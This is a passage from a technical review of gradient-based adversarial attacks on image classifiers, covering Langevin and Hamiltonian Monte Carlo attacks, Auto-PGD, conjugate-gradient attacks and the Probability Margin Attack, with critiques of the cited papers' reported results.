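The noise has to shrink with the square root of the step size α, so an evaluator who divides α by four should only halve the noise. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2018) use a different scaling in *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* to find images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. Their basic update adds noise of standard deviation s to the gradient and multiplies the sum by the step size. Matching the two formulas gives a temperature of αs²/2,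 so reducing the step size also lowers the temperature unless s increases.

Jiang and colleagues note that Langevin sampling will eventually explore the whole space, but there is no precise bound on how long this takes. One reason is that the time to cross a dip of depth D in the loss grows roughly in proportion to exp(D/T), where T is the temperature. For a dip of depth 1, this factor is 2.7 at T = 1 and about 22,000 at T = 0.1. Jiang and colleagues raise and lower the temperature during a run to speed up exploration.

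Some attacks replace the hard budget with a penalty on distance. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, use Langevin dynamics to sample from

p(x) ∝ exp(c₂L(x, y)) · exp(−c₁‖x − x₀‖₂²),

where x₀ is the clean input. The first factor favours inputs with a high loss, with c₂ acting as 1/T, and the second is a Gaussian centred on the clean input. Earlier work covered only targeted attacks, and this density extends the method to any wrong label. However, a sample can lie at any distance from the clean input. With 3,072 pixel values and no influence from the loss, c₁ would have to be about 6,100 to give a typical ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5. To report robust accuracy at a fixed ε, an evaluator would still have to project or discard the samples outside the budget.

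### Height against volume

A Langevin attack weighs the height of a peak against the volume it occupies. The probability of finding the run in a region where the loss is constant is proportional to the region's volume times exp(L/T). For the two flat-topped peaks above, the ratio of the probabilities is

wide : narrow = (5 × exp(6/T)) : (0.1 × exp(8/T)) = 50 × exp(−2/T).

At T = 1, this equals 6.8, so the run spends about seven times as long on the lower, wider peak. At T = 0.25, it spends about 60 times as long on the narrow peak. The two peaks are equally likely at T ≈ 0.51. The runs at T = 1 and T = 0.25 both sample correctly from their target densities, but only the colder run is likely to find the highest loss.

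Volume dominates in high dimensions because the widths in all directions multiply. A 32-by-32 colour image has d = 3,072 values. If one region is just 1% wider than another in every direction, its volume is 1.01³⁰⁷² times as large, or about 19 trillion times. To compensate, the loss in the smaller region must be higher by about 31T, where T is the temperature. If the loss there is only 2 higher, the temperature must be below 0.065 for the run to favour the higher peak. At that temperature, the factor for crossing a dip of depth 1 is above 4 million, so the run may never reach that peak.

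The same effect occurs at rounded peaks. If the loss falls off quadratically in all d directions, its value at samples from the target density averages dT/2 below the peak. For d = 3,072 and T = 1, this shortfall is 1,536, far more than most cross-entropy losses, so the run would not stay near the peak. Reducing the shortfall to 0.5 requires T ≈ 0.0003.

An evaluator measuring robust accuracy needs only one failure per input, so the attack doesn't have to produce a representative sample. A low-temperature run that keeps the best iterate works well for this, as does a run that cools over time. The sampling property is useful for estimating what share of the allowed perturbations cause failures, but the details of the update matter much more for that estimate.

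### Where the sampling guarantee fails

The derivation assumes infinitely small steps. With finite steps, the run samples from a somewhat different density. For a one-dimensional quadratic peak L = −kx²/2, the target density has variance T/k, but the actual run settles at

T / (k(1 − αk/2)).

The variance is about 5% too large at αk = 0.1 and twice the correct value at αk = 1. At αk = 2 or more, the run never settles. A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, so a step size that suits one direction may be far too large for another.

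Projection causes a second error. Under the target density, a pixel has zero probability of lying exactly on the edge of its allowed interval, but clipping regularly puts pixels there. This error shrinks as the steps get smaller. With ordinary attack step sizes, pixels accumulate on the edge, so the share of time a run spends in a region does not equal its probability under the target density.

PGD with Gaussian noise added after the sign step does not sample from exp(L/T), even with tiny steps, because the sign function discards the size of the gradient. In one dimension, a slope three units wide that raises the loss by 9 has the same effect on the sampled density as an equally wide slope that raises it by 0.3. In several dimensions, the signs of the gradient entries usually do not form the gradient of any function, and the density has no simple formula. The method may still be useful as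 a search.

### The cost of the noise

In high dimensions, even large noise weakens an attack only slightly. As with the 28-by-28 greyscale image earlier, the effects of random changes to many pixels on the loss mostly cancel. Suppose the gradient has 3,072 entries of equal size and the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation equal to the sign step α. The sign step then raises the linearised loss by 3,072 units, while the noise typically shifts it up or down by √3072, or about 55. The noise moves the input about as far as the sign step does, but typically changes the loss by only about 1/55 as much.

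At the edge of the budget, the effect is no longer neutral. Suppose a pixel is at its limit and its step points outward. Without noise, clipping leaves the pixel where it is. With noise as large as the step, the combined move points inward about 16% of the time, while clipping cancels every outward move. The average inward shift is

α · E[max(0, −1 − ξ)] ≈ 0.083α,

where ξ is a standard Gaussian variable. If every pixel were at its limit, this shift would lower the linearised loss by about 256 units, far more than the typical random change of 55. Over many steps, the average distance from the edge settles at about 0.13α.

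The loss grows quickly with the noise. When the noise is three times as large as the step, a single update moves the pixel inward by 0.76α on average. An evaluator can avoid most of this loss by switching off the noise for the last few steps, so that pixels with an outward gradient return to the edge, though those steps still count towards the gradient budget.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A Langevin run draws a new random push at every step, so it often doubles back. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) keeps each random push for many steps, which lets it travel further. HMC treats the input as the position of a frictionless puck on a surface whose height is −log p(x), so likely inputs lie in the valleys.

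Each round starts by drawing a random velocity v from a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm then simulates the puck's motion in short steps:

v ← v + (α/2)∇log p(x)

x ← x + αv

v ← v + (α/2)∇log p(x).

At the end of the path, it computes the total energy H(x, v) = −log p(x) + ‖v‖₂²/2 and accepts the new position with probability

min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)).

If the algorithm rejects the new position, the run stays at the old one for that round. Exact motion would keep the energy constant, so the algorithm would accept every proposal. Finite steps introduce errors, which the accept-or-reject rule corrects. This correction relies on the motion being reversible, meaning that reversing the velocity at the end of a path leads back to its start.

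If HMC simulates one step per round without rejection, the position changes by αv + (α²/2)∇log p(x), which is the Langevin update with η = α²/2. HMC therefore links the two modifications of PGD, because its velocity persists like momentum and its random draws are noise.

### HMCAM

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*, built an attack on this idea and named it Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Accumulated Momentum (HMCAM). Its velocity is a moving average of the loss gradients, with a decay rate of 0.95. It also keeps a running average of the squared gradients for each pixel, with a decay rate of 0.999, and uses the largest average so far, ê. Leaving out small corrections, each pixel i moves by

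min(ε, α/√êᵢ) · sign(vᵢ).

This is the same kind of per-pixel scaling as in the other adaptive attacks, with a cap of ε on each move. The attack projects the input back into the budget after every step. After an inner run of T steps, it accepts or rejects the endpoint, resets all the averages to zero and starts another inner run from the current position. After S inner runs, it returns the resulting sequence of inputs.

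Wang and colleagues claim that this produces "multiple fair samples" from the distribution of adversarial examples, but the printed algorithm does not support the claim. HMC draws a random velocity at the start of each round, whereas HMCAM sets the velocity to zero. It starts from the clean input, and nothing inside an inner run is random, so each starting point leads to only one endpoint. If the attack rejects that endpoint, the next inner run proposes it again. The whole attack can therefore visit only one predetermined sequence of endpoints, and randomness affects only how long it stays at each one. Such a process cannot represent a distribution spread over the perturbation budget.

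The accept-or-reject rule cannot correct this. The step sizes depend on the gradients collected along the way, and clipping can send several positions to the same point, so running the motion backwards does not recover the start. The printed rule also uses H_end − H_start instead of the standard H_start − H_end. Because HMCAM sets the height of the surface equal to the loss, this reversal makes the attack favour higher losses, but it also favours larger velocities. Since the velocity starts at zero, the velocity term can only make acceptance more likely, even when the loss has fallen.

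The paper supports its claim with a two-dimensional plot of 500 adversarial versions of one image. The HMCAM examples look more varied than those from 500 restarts of PGD or from 500 successive iterates of MI-FGSM. However, variety does not show that the examples occur with the right frequencies, and successive iterates of a single run are bound to be similar. Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on adversarial versions of 50 training images. The classifiers trained with HMCAM were comparable in robustness to those trained with other methods on up to 100 times as many images. That suggests the HMCAM sequence contains useful variation, but a deterministic search could also produce such variation.

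In effect, HMCAM is an adaptive momentum attack that periodically resets its momentum. Wang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, with ε = 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives white-box success rates in percent. "Momentum PGD" is their combination of MI-FGSM and PGD, and AI-FGSM is HMCAM with a single inner run and no reset. HMCAM used two inner runs of 50 steps, and the other attacks used 100 steps.

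| Model | PGD | Momentum PGD | AI-FGSM | HMCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 98.12 | 98.93 | 98.76 | 98.76 |
| VGG-16 | 80.55 | 83.64 | 86.76 | 93.29 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 96.60 | 98.02 | 97.65 | 97.75 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.34 | 97.83 | 96.49 | 96.39 |

On three of the four models, HMCAM did slightly worse than momentum PGD and matched AI-FGSM to within 0.1 points. Resetting the momentum and applying the accept-or-reject rule made a clear difference only on VGG-16, where HMCAM beat AI-FGSM by 6.5 points.

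HMCAM had a larger advantage in targeted attacks on three adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Two of them also had denoising layers, which filter the network's internal features. All attacks were white-box, with ε = 16/255. Each cell gives the success rate in percent after 10 and 100 steps.

| Model | PGD | Momentum PGD | HMCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5.48 / 31.04 | 4.01 / 24.63 | 17.29 / 35.07 |
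| ResNet-152 with denoising | 4.93 / 27.65 | 3.51 / 22.07 | 14.69 / 31.52 |
| ResNeXt-101 with denoising | 5.00 / 31.56 | 3.44 / 23.78 | 17.54 / 36.36 |

Momentum PGD was weaker than PGD in every case. HMCAM led PGD by 10 to 13 points after 10 steps but by only 4 to 5 points after 100, which means much of its advantage was speed. The comparison did not include AI-FGSM, so it is unclear whether the adaptive step sizes or the resets produced the gain.

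In transfer attacks from ResNeXt-29 to DenseNet-121, PGD succeeded on 69.13% of images, momentum PGD on 76.55% and HMCAM on 78.37%. The paper's discussion gives momentum PGD's rate as 42.53%, but the results table lists that figure as HMCAM's rate against VGG-16, so HMCAM's lead over momentum PGD is 1.8 points rather than the 36 the discussion implies. HMCAM's lead was larger against an adversarially trained ResNet-32 when the attacks used an ensemble of the other models as the substitute. PGD succeeded on 13.88% of images in that test, momentum PGD on 21.23%, AI-FGSM on 28.31% and HMCAM on 30.11%. AI-FGSM, which has neither resets nor repeated accept-or-reject decisions, achieved most of HMCAM's improvement over momentum PGD.

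Wang and colleagues also tried targeted attacks on three commercial celebrity-recognition services, using ten image pairs for each. HMCAM produced five images per pair, and they counted a success only if all five fooled the service. HMCAM succeeded on eight pairs against Clarifai, two against AWS and one against Azure, compared with three, zero and zero for a competition attack. Ten pairs are too few to measure small differences between attacks.

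### Langevin sampling in adversarial training

Adversarial training with Langevin methods uses perturbations sampled from a distribution instead of the single perturbation that PGD finds. The resulting models can be more robust even if the sampler is a weak attack, so training results should be interpreted separately from attack results.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, provide a theoretical reason for the change. They prove that training against the worst perturbation is equivalent to training against the worst distribution of perturbations. Under mild conditions on the loss, one solution has the density

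λ(δ) = max(0, L(x + δ, y) − μ)/γ.

The distribution gives no weight to perturbations with a loss below the threshold μ, and above μ the weight grows linearly with the loss. As γ approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the perturbations with the maximum loss.

The correct values of μ and γ are unknown in practice, so Robey and colleagues set μ to zero and sample in proportion to the loss itself. They describe this as an over-smoothed approximation. It favours volume much more than exp(L) does. Of the two flat-topped peaks, the wide one would receive 37.5 times the weight of the narrow one, compared with 6.8 times under exp(L).

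Their training method, DALE, samples perturbations with the update

δ ← Π(δ + η · sign(∇log L(x + δ, y) + √(2ηT) · ξ)),

where ξ has a Laplace distribution, which produces large values more often than a Gaussian. The noise is inside the sign function, so every pixel still moves by exactly η and the noise can only reverse its direction. A pixel whose gradient is large compared with the noise nearly always moves uphill. If the gradient entry is a tenth of the noise scale, the uphill and downhill moves nearly cancel, and the average movement is only about 0.095η. The pseudocode in the same paper omits the sign function, which gives an ordinary gradient step plus noise. The two versions behave differently, so a reproduction has to state which one it uses.

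Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested them with 20-step PGD. Training with PGD gave 48.1% robust accuracy and 83.8% accuracy on clean images. DALE reached 51.7% and 82.1% with one setting, and 50.1% and 85.0% with another. However, DALE also adjusts the weight on clean images during training. With that weight fixed, its robust accuracy was between 45.7% and 49.5%, which includes the PGD result. The adaptive weighting therefore accounts for much of the gain. The main comparison also contains no version of DALE without noise.

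*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also compares PGD training and DALE at equal numbers of attack steps during training. Robust accuracy was 23.7% for PGD and 39.0% for DALE with one step, and 41.5% and 50.2% with three. DALE's accuracy on clean images was 5.7 points lower than PGD's with one step and 3.7 points lower with three, so part of the difference in robust accuracy reflects a different balance between clean and robust accuracy.

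In *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020) propose ATENT, which trains a model on its average loss over samples from a density proportional to the exponential of the loss minus a distance penalty. In the ℓ2 version, the gradient of the penalty pulls the input back towards the clean image at every step. This penalty failed to converge for the ℓ∞ norm because the gradient of the largest pixel change affects only one pixel at a time, so the ℓ∞ version drops it and clips at the last step. As printed, this clipping limits the size of the final step, not the total perturbation, so using the formula as an attack requires projecting the whole perturbation instead.

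On a large CIFAR-10 classifier, ATENT training gave 57.23% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255. PGD training with early stopping gave 56.80%, and two other training methods gave 56.61% and 57.39%, so the four methods performed almost equally well.

Jagatap and colleagues also used ATENT to attack the classifier they had trained with it. The table gives robust accuracy in percent after 20 steps of each attack.

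| ε | PGD | ATENT |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.83 | 79.95 |
| 4/255 | 73.35 | 73.76 |
| 8/255 | 57.23 | 59.69 |
| 12/255 | 39.37 | 47.53 |

They describe the two attacks as similar in strength, but PGD found more failures at every ε, and its lead grew to more than 8 points. The comparison may understate ATENT's strength, since the model had been trained to resist ATENT's perturbations. The noise is an unlikely cause of the weakness if the attack used the same noise setting as training on CIFAR-10. At that setting, a temperature of one millionth, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.00012 per pixel at each step, roughly 1/25 of PGD's step, so the update is almost plain gradient ascent. A more likely cause is that ATENT steps along the raw gradient, whereas PGD moves every pixel by the full step size.

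Zhang and colleagues use Langevin samples to improve a different quantity, probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that the model correctly classifies a randomly perturbed input. Here the perturbation is drawn from the Gaussian distance term. Their training method samples from the full density, including the loss term, and then weights each sample in proportion to exp(−c₂L). With c₂ = 1, two samples with losses of 1 and 3 receive weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

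These weights cancel the factor exp(c₂L) in the sampling density, so the weighted average approaches the mean loss under Gaussian noise alone as the number of samples grows. The Langevin sampler changes only which perturbations the estimate uses. Zhang and colleagues report that the method consistently improves probabilistic robustness, a measure that gives almost no weight to failure regions too small for random noise to hit.

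## Testing a model whose gradients are available

When an evaluator has the model's gradients, an attack with momentum finds slightly more failures on most models than a plain attack that uses the same compute, but the step size and the loss usually matter more. The most useful comparison comes from Croce and Hein, who ran PGD with and without momentum on 43 classifiers while testing Auto-PGD. There is less evidence on adding noise at each iteration, because most noisy attacks also differ from PGD in other ways.

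### How Auto-PGD works

Auto-PGD is PGD with momentum on the positions and a step size that adapts during the run. The evaluator chooses only the number of steps. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step after the first has two parts:

z = Π(xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75(z − xₜ) + 0.25(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)).

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size η. The second moves the input 75% of the way to z and adds 25% of the last movement.

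Auto-PGD's momentum is weak. Suppose a pixel has been moving up by η at every step and its gradient then reverses. The new gradient contributes −0.75η and the last movement +0.25η, so the pixel moves back by 0.5η. As long as η stays constant and no clipping occurs, the last movement can never outweigh the current gradient. Momentum therefore makes the backward step smaller, but it cannot keep the pixel moving up through a brief gradient reversal, as MI-FGSM with μ = 1 can.

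Croce and Hein added momentum because the early steps are very large. The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of a pixel's allowed interval, so the gradient step sends every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its interval. Large steps explore the whole perturbation budget, and smaller steps later in the run increase the loss near the best point found so far.

Auto-PGD checks its progress at fixed points in the run. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, the attack halves η if either of these conditions holds:

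- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss so far has not increased since then.

At the first checkpoint, η stays the same only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. The second condition detects cycles that the first one misses. For example, if a run repeats four small rises and one large fall, 80% of its steps raise the loss but it never improves on its best point. After halving η, the attack continues from the best point so far.

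Auto-PGD's large first step can help or hurt. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a plain attack with step size 1 got stuck at the dip between x = 3 and x = 4. Auto-PGD's first step has size 20, so clipping puts the input at x = 10, where the model already fails. In the other version of the example, the failures lie around the peak at x = 3, and the plain attack found one on its second step. The loss at x = 10 is only 4. Auto-PGD again jumps to x = 10 and stays there, because the gradient points outward and x = 10 is the best point it has visited.

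### Momentum at a fixed step size

Croce and Hein gave every attack 100 steps and five restarts, or 500 gradients per input. They ran PGD and momentum PGD with three fixed step sizes, ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Comparing the two at the same step size isolates the effect of momentum. Momentum PGD used the same weights as Auto-PGD, 0.75 and 0.25, so any difference between their results comes from Auto-PGD's adaptive step size and its returns to the best point.

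The table gives robust accuracy in percent, averaged over the 43 models. The plain PGD averages come from each model's published results. The CW loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the correct class's logit, and the DLR loss is a rescaled version of it.

| Loss | Plain PGD, step ε/4 | Momentum PGD, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55.02 | 54.84 | 54.00 |
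| CW | 50.60 | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| DLR | 50.74 | 50.47 | 48.53 |

Momentum lowered the average by 0.18 to 0.27 points. The adaptive step size lowered it by a further 0.84 to 1.94 points.

With the cross-entropy loss, momentum lowered robust accuracy on 30 models, left it unchanged on six and raised it on seven. The median reduction was only 0.03 percentage points, or three images in a test set of 10,000. Momentum helped most on the nine MNIST models, where it lowered robust accuracy by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.09 points on the other 34. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the 8/255 used for most of the CIFAR-10 models, which may give an attack without momentum more chances to get stuck.

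Momentum had a larger effect at a step size of 2ε, lowering average robust accuracy by 0.42 points with cross-entropy. It improved the attack on 33 models and weakened it on nine. Plain PGD with this step size moves each pixel between the two ends of its interval, while momentum lets the pixel stop in between. Croce and Hein suggest that some defences make the loss surface unsuitable for gradient-based search, and that PGD with very large steps works better on them because it acts as an informed random search. On one such CIFAR-10 classifier, plain PGD with step size 2ε measured 62.52% robust accuracy, momentum PGD 68.88% and Auto-PGD 69.36%. AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy to 36.45%, so all three attacks had overestimated it by at least 26 points.

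Auto-PGD beat the best of the six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with the DLR loss. Auto-PGD also saves computation, because finding the best of the six versions requires running them all. Croce and Hein reported the average for momentum PGD with step ε/4 because it was most often the best of the six. But with cross-entropy, momentum PGD with step 2ε had a lower average, 54.70%, which reduces Auto-PGD's lead from 0.84 to 0.70 points.

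These results cover only weak momentum. MI-FGSM retains past gradients for longer, and its white-box results are mixed. In tests by Wang and colleagues, adding its momentum to PGD helped on CIFAR-10 classifiers but weakened targeted attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, possibly because pixel changes that had reached the perturbation limit were slow to reverse.

### Why the loss matters more

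Replacing cross-entropy with the CW loss lowered average robust accuracy under plain PGD by 4.4 points, about 25 times the effect of momentum. Three classifiers account for roughly three quarters of that drop, but the average drop on the other 40 was still just over one point.

One of the three is the CIFAR-10 classifier whose cross-entropy gradient is zero for nearly every pixel. With that loss, Auto-PGD and all six fixed-step attacks gave the same robust accuracy, 78.94%. Momentum could not improve the cross-entropy attack because the earlier gradients it accumulates were zero too. With the CW loss, plain PGD gave 40.28% and momentum PGD gave 40.21%.

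The CW gradient contains no probabilities, so it does not vanish when the model is confident. It does still depend on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle mask it. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes this dependence by dividing by a second difference of logits:

DLR(x, y) = −(z(y) − max z(i)) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over the wrong classes i.

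Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 10, 7 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −3/8. Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change the loss, but it reduces the second class's probability to about exp(−300), which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient disappears. The DLR loss is defined only for three or more classes and is positive only when the model is wrong.

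The CW loss sometimes works better than DLR. On the classifier with zero gradients, momentum PGD with step ε/4 gave a robust accuracy of 50.03% with DLR, about ten points higher than with CW. However, when Croce and Hein compared the best attack version for each loss, CW beat DLR by at most 5 points and was up to 21 points worse.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy, then once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes with a targeted form of DLR. It also includes FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all of these attacks fail.

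On 49 models, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind. In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targeted DLR runs found more failures than five untargeted runs, but they also used more gradients (900 instead of 500).

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the strongest component on MNIST, where momentum had given its largest gains. On the MNIST classifier by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 90.88% under plain PGD with cross-entropy and step ε/4, 90.29% under momentum PGD and 88.56% under Square Attack. Momentum closed about a quarter of the gap between plain PGD and Square Attack.

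### Conjugate gradients

Some later attacks use past gradients more aggressively. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, kept Auto-PGD's step-size rule but replaced its momentum. Their Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG) accumulates gradients with a weight β that it recalculates at every step. Writing gₜ for the current gradient, sₜ for the search direction and d = gₜ − gₜ₋₁ for the latest change in the gradient, the update is

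βₜ = −(gₜ · d) / (sₜ₋₁ · d)

sₜ = gₜ + βₜ · sₜ₋₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η · sign(sₜ)).

This value of β makes the new direction perpendicular to the latest change in the gradient, so sₜ · d = 0. On a strictly convex quadratic function of n variables, a conjugate gradient method with the ideal step length reaches the optimum within n steps. That guarantee does not apply to ACG, because it maximizes a network's loss rather than such a quadratic, uses only the sign of the direction, and projects the result.

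Unlike the weight in ordinary momentum, ACG's weight β can be negative. Suppose an input has two pixels, the previous gradient and search direction were both (2, 1), and the new gradient is (3, 1). The gradient has changed by (1, 0), so β = −1.5 and the new direction is (0, −0.5). ACG decreases the second pixel, even though both gradients are positive there, and leaves the first unchanged. PGD and MI-FGSM would increase both pixels. ACG keeps the negative β, whereas some conjugate gradient programs replace it with zero, which would give a plain gradient step here.

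Yamamura and colleagues tested ACG and Auto-PGD on 64 models trained for robustness, each with the CW loss, 100 steps and five restarts. ACG found more failures on 63 of the models. Its lead exceeded one percentage point on only six models, and its largest lead was 6.1 points. One run of ACG matched or beat five runs of Auto-PGD on about three quarters of the models, using a fifth of the gradients. The two attacks took almost the same time per step.

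ACG seems to improve on Auto-PGD by trying more of the wrong classes. The CW loss compares the correct class with whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. On CIFAR-10, that wrong class changed at least once during the search for 42.47% of inputs with ACG but only 1.36% with Auto-PGD. When ACG succeeded and Auto-PGD failed, the two attacks ended on different classes 96% of the time.

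Yamamura and colleagues also switched between conjugate and ordinary gradient directions during a run, on the classifier where ACG had its largest lead. Auto-PGD succeeded on 49.67% of images and ACG on 55.77%. Using conjugate directions only while the step size was 2ε, and ordinary gradients afterwards, also gave 55.77%. The reverse order gave 50.85%. On this model, ACG therefore gained almost all its advantage while its steps were largest.

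An evaluator can also target several classes. On the same classifier, Croce and Hein's targeted Auto-PGD left 41.74% robust accuracy, compared with 44.23% for ACG, but it used 900 gradients and ACG used 500.

*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReACG, a version of ACG that increases the distance between consecutive points. The paper reports that ReACG is stronger than ACG, especially on ImageNet models.

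### A strong attack without momentum

The Probability Margin Attack (PMA) is about as strong as AutoAttack without using past gradients. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) combined sign steps with a new loss, p_max − p(y), where p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class and p(y) is the probability of the correct class. In a 100-step run, the first 25 steps use only one of the two probabilities, and the rest use the full loss. The step size falls from 2ε towards zero in each stage, so the second stage starts with large steps again.

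On 29 of the highest-ranked models in RobustBench, a public leaderboard, robust accuracy under PMA was within 0.4 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It was slightly lower under PMA on two models and equal on one. In a timing test, PMA took about 3% as long as AutoAttack.

Xie and colleagues also ran plain PGD and Auto-PGD with the same losses and 100 steps each on these 29 models. Averaging their results gives a useful comparison:

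- Replacing PGD with Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy by 0.18 points with cross-entropy and 0.08 points with the probability margin loss.
- Replacing cross-entropy with the probability margin loss lowered plain PGD's figure by 2.6 points.

The first change includes every difference between PGD and Auto-PGD, so momentum alone probably contributed even less. Auto-PGD had a larger advantage in the 2020 comparison, which included several defences with misleading gradients.

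The same paper casts doubt on ACG's advantage. The table shows the robust accuracy (%) of five CIFAR-10 classifiers after 100 steps of each attack. PGD and Auto-PGD used the CW loss.

| Classifier (clean accuracy) | PGD | Auto-PGD | ACG | PMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 (92.16%) | 68.62 | 68.55 | 68.63 | 67.72 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (92.44%) | 68.22 | 68.18 | 68.26 | 67.33 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (92.23%) | 67.79 | 67.70 | 67.78 | 66.80 |
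| WideResNet-106-16 (88.50%) | 65.65 | 65.52 | 65.62 | 64.69 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (93.25%) | 71.56 | 71.54 | 71.58 | 70.67 |

ACG matched plain PGD to within 0.04 points and did slightly worse than Auto-PGD on every model. The table omits two classifiers whose published ACG figures are identical, which suggests a copying error. Xie and colleagues do not state which loss they used with ACG, so a different loss could explain why their results differ from the 2022 results.

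A lead of a few tenths of a point in a single paper is weak evidence for an update rule, because differences in code or tuning could also explain it. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations, found that very few attacks beat all their competitors. It also found implementation problems that kept many attacks from reaching better solutions or from running at all. It criticizes papers proposing new attacks for using different experimental setups, settings and numbers of model calls.

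A momentum attack might still be worth running if it succeeded on inputs that other attacks miss. Xie and colleagues tested this by adding a second attack to PMA on ten CIFAR-10 models. Adding either plain PGD or Auto-PGD, both with the probability margin loss, lowered robust accuracy by 0.06 points on average. Adding targeted Auto-PGD lowered it by 0.14 points, but that attack ran against nine classes and so used nine times as many gradients.

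Replacing sign steps with Adam's scaled momentum steps weakened all eight attacks on all six models tested, by 0.6 to 6.5 points. The Adam version also passed the perturbation through a tanh function and used its own learning rate, so this result does not isolate the effect of momentum. Still, it shows that the advantage of adaptive scaling in AdaMI's tests does not extend to every attack built on the same idea.

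PMA's loss depends on probabilities, so its gradient, like that of cross-entropy, vanishes when the model is extremely confident. These tests could not reveal this weakness because all the models compared were adversarially trained. On an unfamiliar defence, an evaluator should check for zero gradients before relying on PMA.

The choice of test images can also change the result far more than the update rule does. Xie and colleagues attacked five leading ImageNet models on one million web images and measured how often the predicted label stayed the same. The share fell from above 59% on ImageNet to below 19% on the web images. They acknowledge that the two image collections are mismatched, so the drop does not show that the standard ImageNet figures are wrong. On the web images, switching from PGD with cross-entropy to PMA lowered the share by 3.6 to 11.9 points.

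### Noise against restarts

A fair test of per-iteration noise compares it with restarts of plain PGD that use the same number of gradients. Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, came close to such a test. Their method, DSNGD, calculates one gradient per step at a noisy copy of the current input and averages it with the gradients from earlier steps:

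Gₜ = Σ wᵢ ∇ₓL(xᵢ + ξᵢ, y), summed over steps i = 1, …, t.

The weights wᵢ set the influence of each step. The attack then moves the input by a sign step along Gₜ. Reusing the earlier gradients avoids the extra computation of ordinary gradient smoothing, but those gradients describe the loss around positions the attack has already left.

Without the noise, this formula is a momentum attack. Comparing DSNGD with plain PGD therefore tests momentum and noise together.

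DSNGD also adjusts the size of the noise during the run, using the derivative of the loss with respect to the noise's standard deviation. This derivative comes from the same backward pass as the input gradient, so it requires no extra gradient computation. The printed rule changes the standard deviation in the direction that lowers the loss, although the attack is meant to raise it, so the sign is worth checking in the code before reproducing the method. Schwinn and colleagues found that large noise weakened the attack and very small noise had little effect.

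Each gradient-based attack could use up to 2,000 model evaluations per image, and the tests compared different ways of dividing these between steps and restarts. Plain PGD worked best with 20 to 400 steps and 5 to 100 restarts, depending on the model. The DSNGD version of PGD used 400 steps and five restarts. Across the attacks and datasets tested, adding DSNGD raised success rates by 0.9% to 27.1% and made the attacks 35% faster on average.

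One pair of attacks in the study comes closer to isolating the effect of noise, because both used Nesterov momentum and only one used DSNGD. But DSNGD also changed how the attack averaged its gradients, besides adding noise. The tests also included a defence already known to resist PGD but not stronger attacks, so the largest gains may not apply to an ordinary adversarially trained model.

The other noisy attacks provide no cleaner evidence. Neither the ATENT nor the HMCAM comparison adds noise to PGD while leaving everything else unchanged.

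How strong a baseline restarts provide depends on the gradient budget. With a total of 100 steps, Xie and colleagues found that one long PMA run beat two or five shorter runs on all six models they tested. Five runs of 20 steps left robust accuracy 0.23 to 0.46 points higher than one run of 100. With 2,000 evaluations, Schwinn and colleagues got their best PGD results with at least five restarts. A noisy attack should therefore be compared with one long plain run if it uses 100 gradients, and with plain PGD with several restarts if it uses 2,000.

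## Testing a model through a substitute model

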